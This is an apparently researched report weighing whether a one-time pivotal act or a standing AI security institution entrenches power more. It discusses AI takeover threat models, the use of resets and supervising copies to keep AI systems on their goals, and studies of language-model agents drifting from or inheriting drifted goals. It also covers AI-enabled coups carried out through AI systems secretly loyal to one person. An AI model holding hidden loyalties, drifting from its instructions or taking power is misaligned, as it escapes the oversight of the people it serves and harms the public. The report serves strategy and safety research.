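# Which entrenches power more: a permanent AI security institution or a one-time pivotal act?

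## Pivotal acts and defensive AI services as two ways to prevent catastrophe

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become capable of killing or permanently disempowering humanity, and expect somebody to build a system that does so unless something prevents it. Two proposals for preventing this are pivotal acts and defensive stabilization. A pivotal act is a single large intervention, usually with the help of very powerful AI, that decisively improves humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. Defensive stabilization uses AI services, which are AI systems that each perform bounded tasks for users, to detect and block dangerous actors and systems for as long as any exist.

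Both proposals would let someone stop everyone else from doing things they may badly want to do. Concentrated power here means a small group's ability to impose decisions on everyone else against resistance. Entrenchment means how well that power withstands attempts to remove, reduce or transfer it. Which proposal entrenches power more depends on what each involves, even though a security institution seems to last and an act seems to end.

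### Why one safe developer is not enough

Even if one laboratory builds an AI system that is both very capable and safe, a less careful or less skilled rival can still build an unsafe one a year later. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this problem in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit he co-founded; AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks.) The chips that train AI systems, graphics processing units or GPUs, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI. Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading actor has the capability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it too. He doesn't explain how he arrived at those figures, but his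 argument only requires that more actors gain the capability over time.

He argues that restraint among the powerful only delays the problem unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. Building only weak, harmless systems does not help either, he says, because building something as safe as a sponge does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. Whoever has AGI while few or no others have it must therefore use it to do something very large, which he calls a "pivotal use". His usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world. He does not advocate this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power the task would take. He also denies that a gentler use would be enough, because anything able to prevent every other AGI from coming into existence is too powerful to be safe through weakness alone.

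Technologies other than AI could pose the same kind of problem. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a world in which civilization is almost certain to be devastated by default once technology reaches a certain level. One of his examples is a set of home biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions, so people would not be safe even if most of them behaved well.

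Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that safe AI systems would defeat unsafe ones, partly because people may not trust the safe systems with the necessary freedom and resources, and partly because attack may be easier than defence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains that attackers may have the advantage because a defender has to secure many vulnerabilities, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. If defensive AI could shift the balance toward defence in the domains that matter most, the world would depend less on measures that need global agreement, such as a pause in AI development. Byrnes's remaining options are drastic and include forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, which is close to what people usually mean by a pivotal act, and building a massive defence system, which is close to defensive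 stabilization.

### What makes an act pivotal

*Pivotal act*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the standard definition of a pivotal act as one that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later". Arbital covers AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Researchers once used "pivotal" for ruinous events as well as good ones, which left them without a precise term for actions that secure a good outcome. By late 2021 they had narrowed the word to good events that overturn the current strategic situation, either by securing a good outcome or by making one much more likely.

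The definition of a pivotal act is deliberately strict. Arbital calls the term "guarded", because people who favour a project will want to argue that it affects the fate of the world through a long chain of small influences. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market may be very good things to do, but neither qualifies, because the world would be in as much danger from AI afterwards as before.

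Arbital explains pivotal acts with a deck of cards. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are bad ones, and the many other cards include ordinary AI products such as voice assistants and chess programs. Dealing these ordinary cards doesn't end the game, which continues until an ace appears or some other card stops it. A joker that permanently prevented any ace from being drawn would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal even though play continued, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

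The candidates on Arbital's list are very large technological feats. One is to raise human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. Another is to have an AI with a limited task prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. In the most detailed example, an AI scans the brains of some fifty human researchers and runs them as software at ten thousand times normal speed, so that a century of work on alignment would take less than four days. The researchers might still fail, but the act would count as pivotal because it would change the main factors on which winning depends. The definition depends on the size and direction of the effect and doesn't specify how long the act takes or what the people behind it do next.

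Writers do not always use the term this way. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a forum post, complains that people stretch it to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. One reply to the post allows that a delay can qualify if someone also has a plan for using the extra years to reach a lasting good outcome. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* questions the focus on a lone actor. It distinguishes a pivotal outcome, which many actors might reach together, from a pivotal act by one actor, and warns that a laboratory set on destroying the world's GPUs would frighten its rivals into rushing toward pivotal acts of their own. This report compares a security institution with the single-actor version, in which power is most clearly concentrated.

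A sceptic in the discussion of the term "pivotal act" objected to the idea that safety comes from heroic action. He granted that a SWAT team storming the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but argued that nuclear plants get most of their safety from engineers who intervene at many points and add layers of defence. A defender of pivotal acts answered that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads to a good future without major deliberate events. The sceptic's view of safety as layered, continuing work fits naturally with the proposal for defensive AI services.

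### AI services and the AI-stable world

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI in terms of the tasks it performs for people. In Drexler's model case, language translation, a system could draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry or history, but its task ends once it has translated the text. He argues that a growing collection of such services could come to cover practically every task, including the development of new services. Society would then have the benefits of general intelligence without needing a single agent that pursues its own goals in the world. He still sees danger, because the same services could make it easier to build dangerous agents and could empower malicious people.

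Drexler's answer to that danger is an "AI-stable world", in which well-prepared AI services ensure physical security even against hostile people and misaligned AI systems. Police, military intelligence and arms control already provide an imperfect version of such security. But many of today's defences can also be used to attack, so one country's protection looks like a threat to its neighbour and feeds an arms race. Drexler envisages services that are impartial and genuinely defensive. Preparation for them would range from simulated contests between attackers and defenders to continuing surveillance and enforcement. Such a world could be built before the alignment of AGI agents is solved, because the services would limit what those agents could physically do. He presents this as an abstract sketch and leaves several questions to others, including "the entrenchment of constitutional orders".

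A standing security apparatus is a permanent organization that runs defensive stabilization and can compel others to comply. The term is not Drexler's, and his sketch does not specify who would operate the services or answer for them. Arbital lists a similar arrangement, a unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies, as a borderline pivotal act, so the two proposals partly overlap.

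### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals combined. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, stresses that whether a lead is large enough depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be secure against later attacks as well as present ones.

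Drexler also treats advantage as relative. He distinguishes capabilities that are enormous by present standards from capabilities that exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. If defenders already had superintelligent services, a newly built superintelligence would have enormous capabilities but no such advantage over the rest of civilization. This is why he emphasizes preparing early. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, by contrast, places the pivotal act in the short period when one actor or a handful have AGI. An actor who could destroy every GPU on Earth against the owners' will would nearly have a decisive strategic advantage, at least during the operation.

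*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among other powers, this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that stayed almost invisible in daily life and enforced only a few background conditions, such as security.

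Bostrom finds a singleton attractive because it could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. The risk is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad. A badly governed state today can lose people to emigration or fall behind its competitors, and its citizens can look abroad for a better model, but a bad singleton would face no such outside correction.

An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without founding a singleton. It might hold that advantage for a month, use it for one act and then lose it. A singleton can also form without any one actor first dominating the others, for example if states gradually agree to create one because they cannot otherwise manage a shared danger.

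### The argument in four premises

*Take 6*, a short forum essay, argues that defensive AI services would entrench power, and calls Drexler's future "Orwellian". Anyone may now build an AI, it says, but long-term stability probably requires ending that freedom and restricting unfiltered access to superintelligent services. The essay borrows a joke, Moore's law of mad science, which holds that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. It reasons that once the figure reaches 70, almost everyone is a potential threat and has to live under restrictions. The people who hold power at the start would get the superintelligent services and use them to preserve the status quo through complete surveillance and control. The essay is one of a daily series of "hot takes", and it asserts these consequences more than it demonstrates them.

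A commenter asked why the charge should fall on Drexler's model in particular, since any system that prevents people from developing rogue AGI seems to have the same implication. The author agreed that it was not very specific. To turn the complaint into a reason for preferring a pivotal act, one has to add that an act avoids the permanent control which the services require. The following reconstruction supplies the missing steps and joins them to the parts that already have authors:

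1. A pivotal act is finished once it is done.
2. Those who carried it out then give up, or lose, the power that they used.
3. Defensive AI services need a permanent institution that can coerce people.
4. Such an institution is harder to remove than whatever power is left over from an act.

Conclusion: the standing security apparatus entrenches power more than the pivotal act does.

Arbital's description of events that decisively settle a win makes it plausible that a pivotal act is finished once done, but *We should think about the pivotal act again* asks what would stop people from building new GPUs after the old ones had burned. The claim that the actors would give up power has the least support in this literature, and it goes beyond Arbital's definition, which covers an act's effects but not the actors' later conduct. *Take 6* makes the case for a coercive institution and also suggests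 that present elites would use it to lock in the existing power structure. Bostrom gives a reason to fear that such an institution would last, writing that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies allowed it to suppress every internal challenge. Even *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, which proposes international monitoring and enforcement, includes safeguards against "tyrannical power concentration" by the enforcing body.

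Premise 4 is the direct comparison. Premises 1 and 2 make it plausible, because if the act is over and the actors have stepped back, little power remains for anyone to remove. The conclusion is only about entrenchment, so someone could accept it and still prefer the permanent institution because they think it is more likely to prevent the catastrophe or less likely to start a war.

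## What makes concentrated power last, and what advanced AI changes

Premise 4 compares how hard two kinds of power are to remove. People arguing about it can easily confuse this with how much power somebody holds at the peak, how long they hold it, or how long its effects last. A pivotal act might need overwhelming power for a week and shape the world for a thousand years without necessarily leaving anyone with power that everyone else was unable to take back.

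### Peak, duration, effects and difficulty of removal

Suppose a conqueror takes a city, kills its ruling family and leaves after a month. At its peak, his power over the city was close to total, but it ended when he left. The effects may last for centuries, since the old family never returns and whoever replaces it may govern quite differently. But the conqueror no longer rules the city, so the inhabitants don't have to overthrow him.

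A small government office that licenses lamps for lighthouses might last two hundred years while having little power. Its age alone wouldn't show whether it is entrenched. Ministers may have tried several times to abolish it and lost each time to its supporters in parliament. Or perhaps no minister has ever thought about it, and one signature would end it.

A border treaty can shape two countries long after its negotiators have died and stopped holding any power. If both countries are content with the border, nobody is imposing it on anyone. But if a commission with its own troops keeps the border in place against the wishes of people on both sides, the commission holds concentrated power, and one can ask how hard it would be to remove the commission.

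An act could meet Arbital's definition through its effects alone and leave as little power behind as the conqueror did. Calling an institution permanent is a claim about duration, and it doesn't establish that people who wanted to close it would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, similarly argues more generally that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting the situation would fail.

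### The removal rate

A simple measure of how long power lasts is the yearly removal rate, h, the chance that whoever holds power at the start of a year has lost it by the end. If h is the same every year, the holder keeps power for at least t years with probability (1 − h)^t, and the expected duration is about 1/h years.

| Yearly removal rate (h) | Expected duration | Still in power after 10 years | After 50 years | After 200 years |
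|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 100 years | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a pivotal actor or a global security institution, but they show how much seemingly small differences affect how long a holder lasts. At 5% a year, a holder will more likely than not be gone within fourteen years, while at 0.1% the holder will very probably outlast everyone alive at the start.

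A ruler can lose power in several ways, and removing one of them extends the expected rule much more when few others remain. When the separate rates are small, they roughly add up. If the yearly risk is 2% from invasion, 2% from revolt, and 1% from old age and death, the total is 5% and the expected rule is twenty years. A cure for ageing would lower the total to 4% and add only five years. Ending the risk of invasion and revolt, but not ageing, would lower it to 1% and raise the expected rule to a hundred years.

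The removal rate is an imperfect measure of entrenchment because it depends on how often people attempt removal as well as how likely they are to succeed. Say the lighthouse office faces one serious attempt at closure per century and has a 90% chance of losing. Its removal rate is 0.9% a year. A regime that faces a serious challenge in three years out of ten, and loses only 3% of those challenges, has the same removal rate. Both would last about 110 years on average, but only the regime is hard to remove. The chance of success also affects how often people try, since they seldom attempt what they expect to fail. Resignations count as removals too, so a power that nobody could seize may still end soon if its holder wants to give it up.

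### Why past governments fell

The most detailed case that AI could push the removal rate close to zero is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper from the AI strategy research institute Forethought by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but their argument does not require superintelligence. They claim that such AI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, whether or not anybody would want to. They examine why past governments failed to last and whether those reasons would still apply.

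One reason concentrated power ends is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

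A world government, like Bostrom's singleton, would face no such outside pressure. This argument relies more on political unification than on AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that a large enough part of the world could establish such a government if it wanted to. They add that a world government hasn't been technically possible for very long, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

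Ageing and death also bring change, because successors and new generations see things differently. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, which would make sense if most dictators lose power for other reasons first. Medicine might one day end ageing in humans, and AI systems don't age. An institution could keep copies of an AI system in many places, so that no accident or assassination would destroy it.

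New technologies and forms of organisation have favoured new values. Agriculture let larger groups live close together, which probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once no major technologies were left to invent. It might stop mattering long before then if one coalition were so dominant, and had so many loyal AI systems, that no plausible invention would let a powerless faction overtake it.

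Finally, many states have fallen to coups and revolutions. Sometimes the army or security forces lead the revolt or stand aside, and sometimes the rebels win even though the state's supporters oppose them throughout. AI systems that shared the regime's goals could replace the supporters who might defect. Rebels would then have to defeat a united regime far stronger than they are.

### How an institution could hold on to its goals

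*AGI and Lock-in* requires an institution both to avoid removal and to keep pursuing what its founders intended. Changes from the inside can cause it to fail the second requirement. Preserving the founders' instructions is the easy part, because computers can store many copies and correct errors in any one of them. If each copy gives a wrong answer 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping copies in distant places also protects the instructions from fires and earthquakes.

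But written instructions leave gaps, and lawmakers can't explain how a clause applies to a technology invented after their death. Finnveden and his co-authors propose storing the goal in an AI system that has learned in great detail what the founders meant. The institution would restart the system from its original state whenever a hard case came up. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution and treating their answers as final.

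Other AI systems would have to learn on the job, and learning might change them. The institution could reset them often, test them in simulated crises, and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. If a line of thought still seemed risky, the institution could stop its systems from pursuing it or, at the extreme, halt all philosophical and technological progress.

The claim that nobody on Earth could overthrow the institution requires it to have uncontested military and economic dominance, be able to produce any number of AI agents that stay aligned with its goals, and try to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as possible. It would then need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or escaping into space to start again beyond its reach.

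The surveillance this would require might be cheap. In 2022, eight data-centre chips rented for about $10 an hour and together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, and the price of computation has been falling for decades. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main doubt about this part of their argument is computer security, because a hack that would be a local problem today could become a worldwide one in such a centralised system.

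An institution like this could make revolution impossible and still let the population change its rules by voting, so it need not be a tyranny. The goals on their list range from enforcing reverence for a religion to keeping civilisation's decisions democratic, and include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Whoever enforced that ban worldwide would do much the same job as a standing security apparatus. The AI wouldn't need to interpret the ban exactly as its drafters would have, provided it stopped every flagrant violation and rarely interfered with normal life.

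The institution also wouldn't have to be this secure from the beginning. It might first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for a few centuries. If h starts at 5% and the institution halves it every ten years, its chance of still being in power after fifty years is about 37%, compared with 8% at a constant 5%. If the halving continues forever, the chance of never losing power is about 36%, because yearly risks that shrink this fast add up to a finite total. Most of the danger lies in the first few decades.

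The same kind of calculation gives a reason to expect some sort of stability. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of this happening within a thousand years is about 63%. The calculation doesn't show which state it would be, and it assumes that the yearly chance stays above some minimum.

Finnveden and his co-authors call the arguments about preserving information and preventing outside disruption solid, but they are less certain that AI systems would keep following the goal. They are especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by allowing no progress at all. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments justify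 at least a 20% credence that this is feasible.

### Doubts about fixed goals and a single winner

People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits, intuitions and beliefs about the world, so learning and new experiences can change them. Nobody knows whether the same will be true of advanced AI. If it is, the learning that keeps an AI security institution competent may also change its goals.

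Current systems provide some evidence, though on much more modest tasks. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how far agents strayed from their instructions over more than 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). Every agent tended to drift more in long tasks that required it to adapt while something in the environment pushed it toward a competing goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and recent models held to that goal well under pressure. But when given a history in which weaker agents had already drifted, the recent models often adopted the drift and failed to correct it.

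Both studies examined drift within a single long run of text, and neither tested an institution with resets and supervisors. Such an institution would still have to worry about inherited drift. A reset clears a bad history, but the restarted system needs a briefing on what has happened in the meantime, and that briefing may come from systems that have drifted. Majority voting won't help if every voter has read the same misleading summary, because their errors are no longer independent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman anticipate this problem and suggest briefing several copies in different ways and letting them argue. That should reduce the risk, although it is hard to see how anyone could show in advance that the risk is gone.

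Their last resort, refusing to think about unsettling things, would also suit some institutions better than others. A monastery could do it, but a security institution exists to recognise new dangers, so it has to learn about new technology. It could avoid this by halting technological development for everyone, but that would require more coercion than blocking a list of known threats.

If the founders failed to align the AI, they could lose their power without anyone else regaining it. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that people who kept building more capable AI without solving the alignment problem would more likely end up ruled by the AI systems than return to ordinary politics, with its coups and elections.

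A different objection, from a reader of MacAskill's summary, is that many immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight until some wiped out others, and natural selection would shape the outcome as it has shaped life on Earth. This counts against any prediction that stability comes automatically, but less against Finnveden and his co-authors, who assume that one institution already dominates. The disagreement is therefore about whether that assumption will come true. MacAskill's partial answer is that if defence became permanently easier than attack, each of several powers could hold its own territory indefinitely, and the initial division would last. He isn't very confident that such mechanisms will arrive, but he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, starts within ten years at over one in three.

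### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

Of the ways AI could lower the removal rate, replacing human supporters probably requires the fewest assumptions about the distant future. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines this possibility. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions, and a large workforce to keep the economy going. These people all hold some power because they can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a ruler would no longer have to persuade them.

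In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives the example of military rulers in Ghana who handed power back to a more democratic government because dissatisfaction had spread so widely that they could not govern without the people who had stopped cooperating. He also points out that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president would have great difficulty getting their help to seize power. An automated army would have whatever loyalties its designers and commanders had given it.

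The report identifies three risk factors. AI systems in a government or an army could be openly loyal to one leader, and would follow orders that many people would refuse. AI systems could also appear to serve an institution while being secretly loyal to somebody else, such as an executive of the company that built them. And a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities nobody else could match, leaving others unable to keep them in check. The factors reinforce each other, since exclusive access makes it easier to build in either kind of loyalty. All three require AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025.

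These factors mostly affect how someone might gain power, but replacing human cooperators also affects how long they could keep it. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force once machines could do the strikers' work, and a new ruler could even discard the allies who had helped in the coup. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies rather than taxpayers would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as has often happened in countries rich in oil or minerals.

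The report's safeguards are meant to prevent anyone from concentrating power. Developers and governments would write rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and no single person would direct enough military AI to stage one. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties, and security measures would apply even to senior executives. Developers would also share their capabilities with several independent bodies, and governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier.

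Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because removing some of them would require other people's consent, and partly because many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. They also advise against centralising AI development in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Supporters of a global security apparatus would presumably argue that it is necessary for this reason.

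It is hard to write rules for the moments that matter most, such as a constitutional crisis. In such a crisis, authorities disagree about what the law is, and an AI system that has to follow the law needs some way of choosing between them. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson describes AI systems that would help maintain a balance of power by following the law and company rules and reporting suspicious activity to several powerful people. Hadshar, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI.

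Anthropic has put something like the first of these ideas into the constitution it publishes for its AI model, Claude, which describes how the model should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This is an attempt to give AI the reluctance to follow such orders that would be lost if machines replaced people.

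An article in Lawfare questions whether Anthropic's constitution for Claude deserves the name, since a real constitution limits a ruler's power to protect the ruled, and Anthropic's doesn't set out to do that. A company that can rewrite the rules and retrain the model is in a much stronger position than a general facing reluctant troops. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the document focuses on the dangers of centralisation and pays too little attention to those of decentralisation and of states too weak to act. That complaint will appeal to anyone who already thinks the world needs a strong security institution.

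Some commenters on the forum post announcing the report *AI-enabled coups* questioned the safeguards. One suggested that in a cynical world, leaders would use the threat of a coup as an excuse to put their allies in charge of supervising AI companies. The commenter didn't endorse this view, but the warning is fair because an oversight body is another position of power that someone could capture.

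Commenters also debated whether a human coup might be a lesser evil than AI takeover. One argued that if a coup would lose 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it, a coup that ruled out AI takeover would be worthwhile whenever the chance of AI takeover exceeded 10%. A defender of the report replied that a successful coup would require AI systems that handed power back to the person they were working for. If they did so, alignment was probably going well and AI takeover was already unlikely, so a coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. Others doubted that this would be such clear evidence of alignment, because a human figurehead might be useful to misaligned systems for a while.

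Work from 2026 suggests that dependence on human cooperation could weaken gradually. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post, argues that a model like Claude Mythos, which Anthropic judged too dangerous for public release, makes some kinds of coup more plausible by reducing the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different types of regime and finds that overreliance on automation, centralised data and gaps in oversight are among the features that enable authoritarianism. These features also appear in democracies and don't depend on especially accurate or advanced AI.

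### What this means for an act and for an institution

All this applies to a pivotal act as well as to a standing security apparatus. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution, but the people who have just carried out a pivotal act would be in a very similar position. On MIRI's account, they start with exclusive or nearly exclusive access to AGI. They may need only a small team, and AI systems may do most of the work. If the act destroyed everyone else's advanced chips, it also removed their most dangerous rivals. They could use their AI systems, which would not age, to protect themselves against revolt.

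The permanent institution would start with different advantages from the pivotal actor: legal authority, a budget, and a network for watching everyone else. It would exist partly to stop rivals from forming. At first it might also employ thousands of human inspectors and analysts who could leak, strike or refuse orders, but automation would gradually remove them. Its AI systems would last no longer than the pivotal actor's and would be no less likely to drift.

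Suppose, for illustration, that without advanced AI the group behind an act would have a 4% chance of being removed each year, and the apparatus a 2% chance. They would last 25 and 50 years on average. If AI cuts both chances by a factor of ten, they would last 250 and 500 years. The apparatus would still last twice as long, but the gap would grow from 25 years to 250. In this example, AI doesn't change which arrangement is harder to remove, but it makes knowing which one far more important.

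The answer could change if AI helped one side more than the other. A permanent institution operates every day, so it has constant reasons to automate and to improve its own security, and it can do so openly. A group that disbands after its pivotal act and destroys its systems gains nothing from these mechanisms, because it no longer holds power. But a group that keeps its systems running, perhaps to stop anyone from rebuilding what it destroyed, can lower its removal rate each year, as the institution can.

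## Whether a pivotal act is finished once it is done

The group behind a pivotal act has to keep its systems running only if the act needs upkeep for its protection to last. Premise 1 assumes that a finished act needs no upkeep, but both critics and supporters of pivotal acts have questioned this.

### New chips for old

*“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) criticised people who argue, jokingly or seriously, that the best or only way to reduce existential risk is for one team with safe AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project. A commenter on the post pointed out that melting the world's GPUs would not be a pivotal act by itself, because people could build new ones. The act would also have to prevent them from doing so. The commenter's two rough examples of how to do this were AI-driven propaganda, which might anger governments less than force would, and a population of long-lived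 machines that did little but destroy GPUs.

Another participant replied that this was exactly the problem, because any real pivotal act would turn the AI team into a world government powered by AGI, which would be very hard to do safely. The participant considered mass propaganda just another form of such a government, and said people would find ways around whatever definition of a GPU the machines used. The person who replied next largely agreed, and added only that nobody meant burning GPUs as a plan.

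A team that stopped everyone from making one kind of chip would have to overrule every government on that matter for as long as the ban lasted, and even that takes a great deal of concentrated power. Calling the team a "world government" is an exaggeration, though, since it wouldn't have to levy taxes or run courts.

Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in an earlier forum discussion. Somebody had proposed destroying every chip factory on Earth, and he refused to call that pivotal because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would have made the old hardware sufficient, and the world would be in the same position as before. A system that destroyed the existing GPU farms and also prevented anyone from building a new machine with more than one networked GPU would count, because it would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to let it resume.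 He added that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever the people who carry it out must do afterwards to keep the situation from deteriorating again. The best-known advocate of pivotal acts therefore already counts the upkeep as part of the act. On his usage, an act might not be over until decades after the initial intervention, and in the meantime somebody would control whether AGI development could resume.

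Arbital hedges twice about pivotal acts that rely on continuing prevention. Its entry on preventing hostile superintelligences describes doing so "only temporarily" as the nice case. This fits with a definition about effects a billion years later if people use the interval to find a lasting solution and then lift the restrictions. The less nice case would be prevention that never stops. Arbital also rates a world government with a monitoring regime as borderline, without explaining why. One plausible reason, using its own image of a deck of cards, is that monitoring can stop anyone from dealing but leaves the same aces in the deck for when the monitoring fails.

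In another forum debate, a participant argued that a pivotal act need not be unilateral, and that an ordinary international moratorium would be one if it lasted long enough to help. They suggested that AI systems with limited tasks could make it last by improving computer security and the tracking of chips. Their opponent replied that enforcement strong enough to matter would take almost every existing government by surprise, and that the resulting distrust and conflict might make extinction more likely. If an effective moratorium does count as a pivotal act, then some pivotal acts consist almost entirely of upkeep, and calling something an act doesn't show that it will be over soon. That depends on how much upkeep it needs and who would supply it.

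### Acts that change the conditions

Some pivotal acts would need little upkeep because they would change what makes the world dangerous. The clearest example is Arbital's, in which fifty researchers run as software. At ten thousand times normal speed, they could do thirty years of alignment work in about 26 hours. If the research needed no slow experiments in the outside world, nobody would have to hold back rival developers for longer than a weekend.

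Critics' standard reply to this example is that a human mind running on a computer sets a lower limit on what AI can do, so AI more capable than people will probably exist before anyone can run fifty such minds at enormous speed. Asking a limited AI to design the necessary computers and scanners may not avoid this problem, because an AI competent at neuroscience may have to be quite general.

The careless rival also remains, since solving the alignment problem doesn't force anyone to use the solution. A forum user who usually had this kind of act in mind described a chain in which an aligned AGI helps create emulated researchers, who then create a fully aligned AI. The user said none of this involves physically interfering with anyone. But if somebody were about to destroy the world, the researchers or their AI would have to step in. The user hoped that a large lead and honest persuasion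 would make this unnecessary, but admitted that it was a lot to ask.

The power left over therefore depends on who adopts the solution. If it is cheap and everybody adopts it, the people who found it have no more power than the inventors of a vaccine. If they keep it to themselves, or if others won't use it, they have an aligned superintelligence that nobody else can match, and they would be much more powerful than a group that had only destroyed some hardware.

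Raising human intelligence has a different drawback, its slowness. Arbital also sets a high bar, counting even a widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of 120 as only a borderline pivotal act. Smarter people wouldn't need an enforcer to keep them smart, and the benefits would be spread widely if many families had access to the treatment. But enhancement through genes takes a generation, since the children have to grow up before they can do any research, and something must hold AI back until then. The forum user who described the chain of emulations now thinks that humanity should stop AI development and turn to human enhancement, until some later generation can deal with alignment. That plan depends on someone else enforcing the halt for twenty or thirty years.

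### Delays that lapse

An act can also just give people more time. When Yudkowsky dismissed the destruction of chip factories, another participant objected that ten years would matter a great deal to people who otherwise had six months to two years to live, because they would have five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. A different forum user's default example is a ten-year delay that researchers spend on alignment. This user expects the problem to become much easier once people know what AGI looks like, but not so easy that a leading laboratory could solve it with a six-month head start.

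Premise 1 fits these acts best. Once the chips are gone, the delay lasts as long as rebuilding takes, and nobody has to do anything to maintain it. The group that carried out the act could dissolve the next morning, though whether it would is a separate question. Any power it kept would be for some purpose other than maintaining the delay.

But if the ten years run out and nobody has solved the problem, the world will face the same danger as before, perhaps with less trust and with new laboratories that are better hidden. The group that acted once would then have the same reason to act again. It could foresee this from the first day, so if it took the danger seriously, it would hesitate to dismantle the only tool that had worked. Few people who believed the alternative was extinction would let the delay lapse if the research had failed.

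One supporter of pivotal acts thinks fixed delays are a gamble, because people are so often wrong when they promise to solve something new within a set number of years. This supporter prefers plans that can hold AGI back for as long as necessary, and says Yudkowsky's own examples are all of this kind. An open-ended delay is safer in one respect, but someone has to maintain it for as long as it lasts.

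### Acts that somebody must repeat

Suppose that an act destroys the world's AI hardware, that rebuilding takes five years, and that solving the alignment problem takes thirty. The thirty years are an assumption, though not a strange one in this debate. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, described the research effort that alignment might need as "plausibly multi-generational" in a written statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office. The group would have to act six times, once at the start and then every five years until year 25. It would have to keep the capability ready throughout those 25 years and watch the whole world to know where people were rebuilding and how far they had got.

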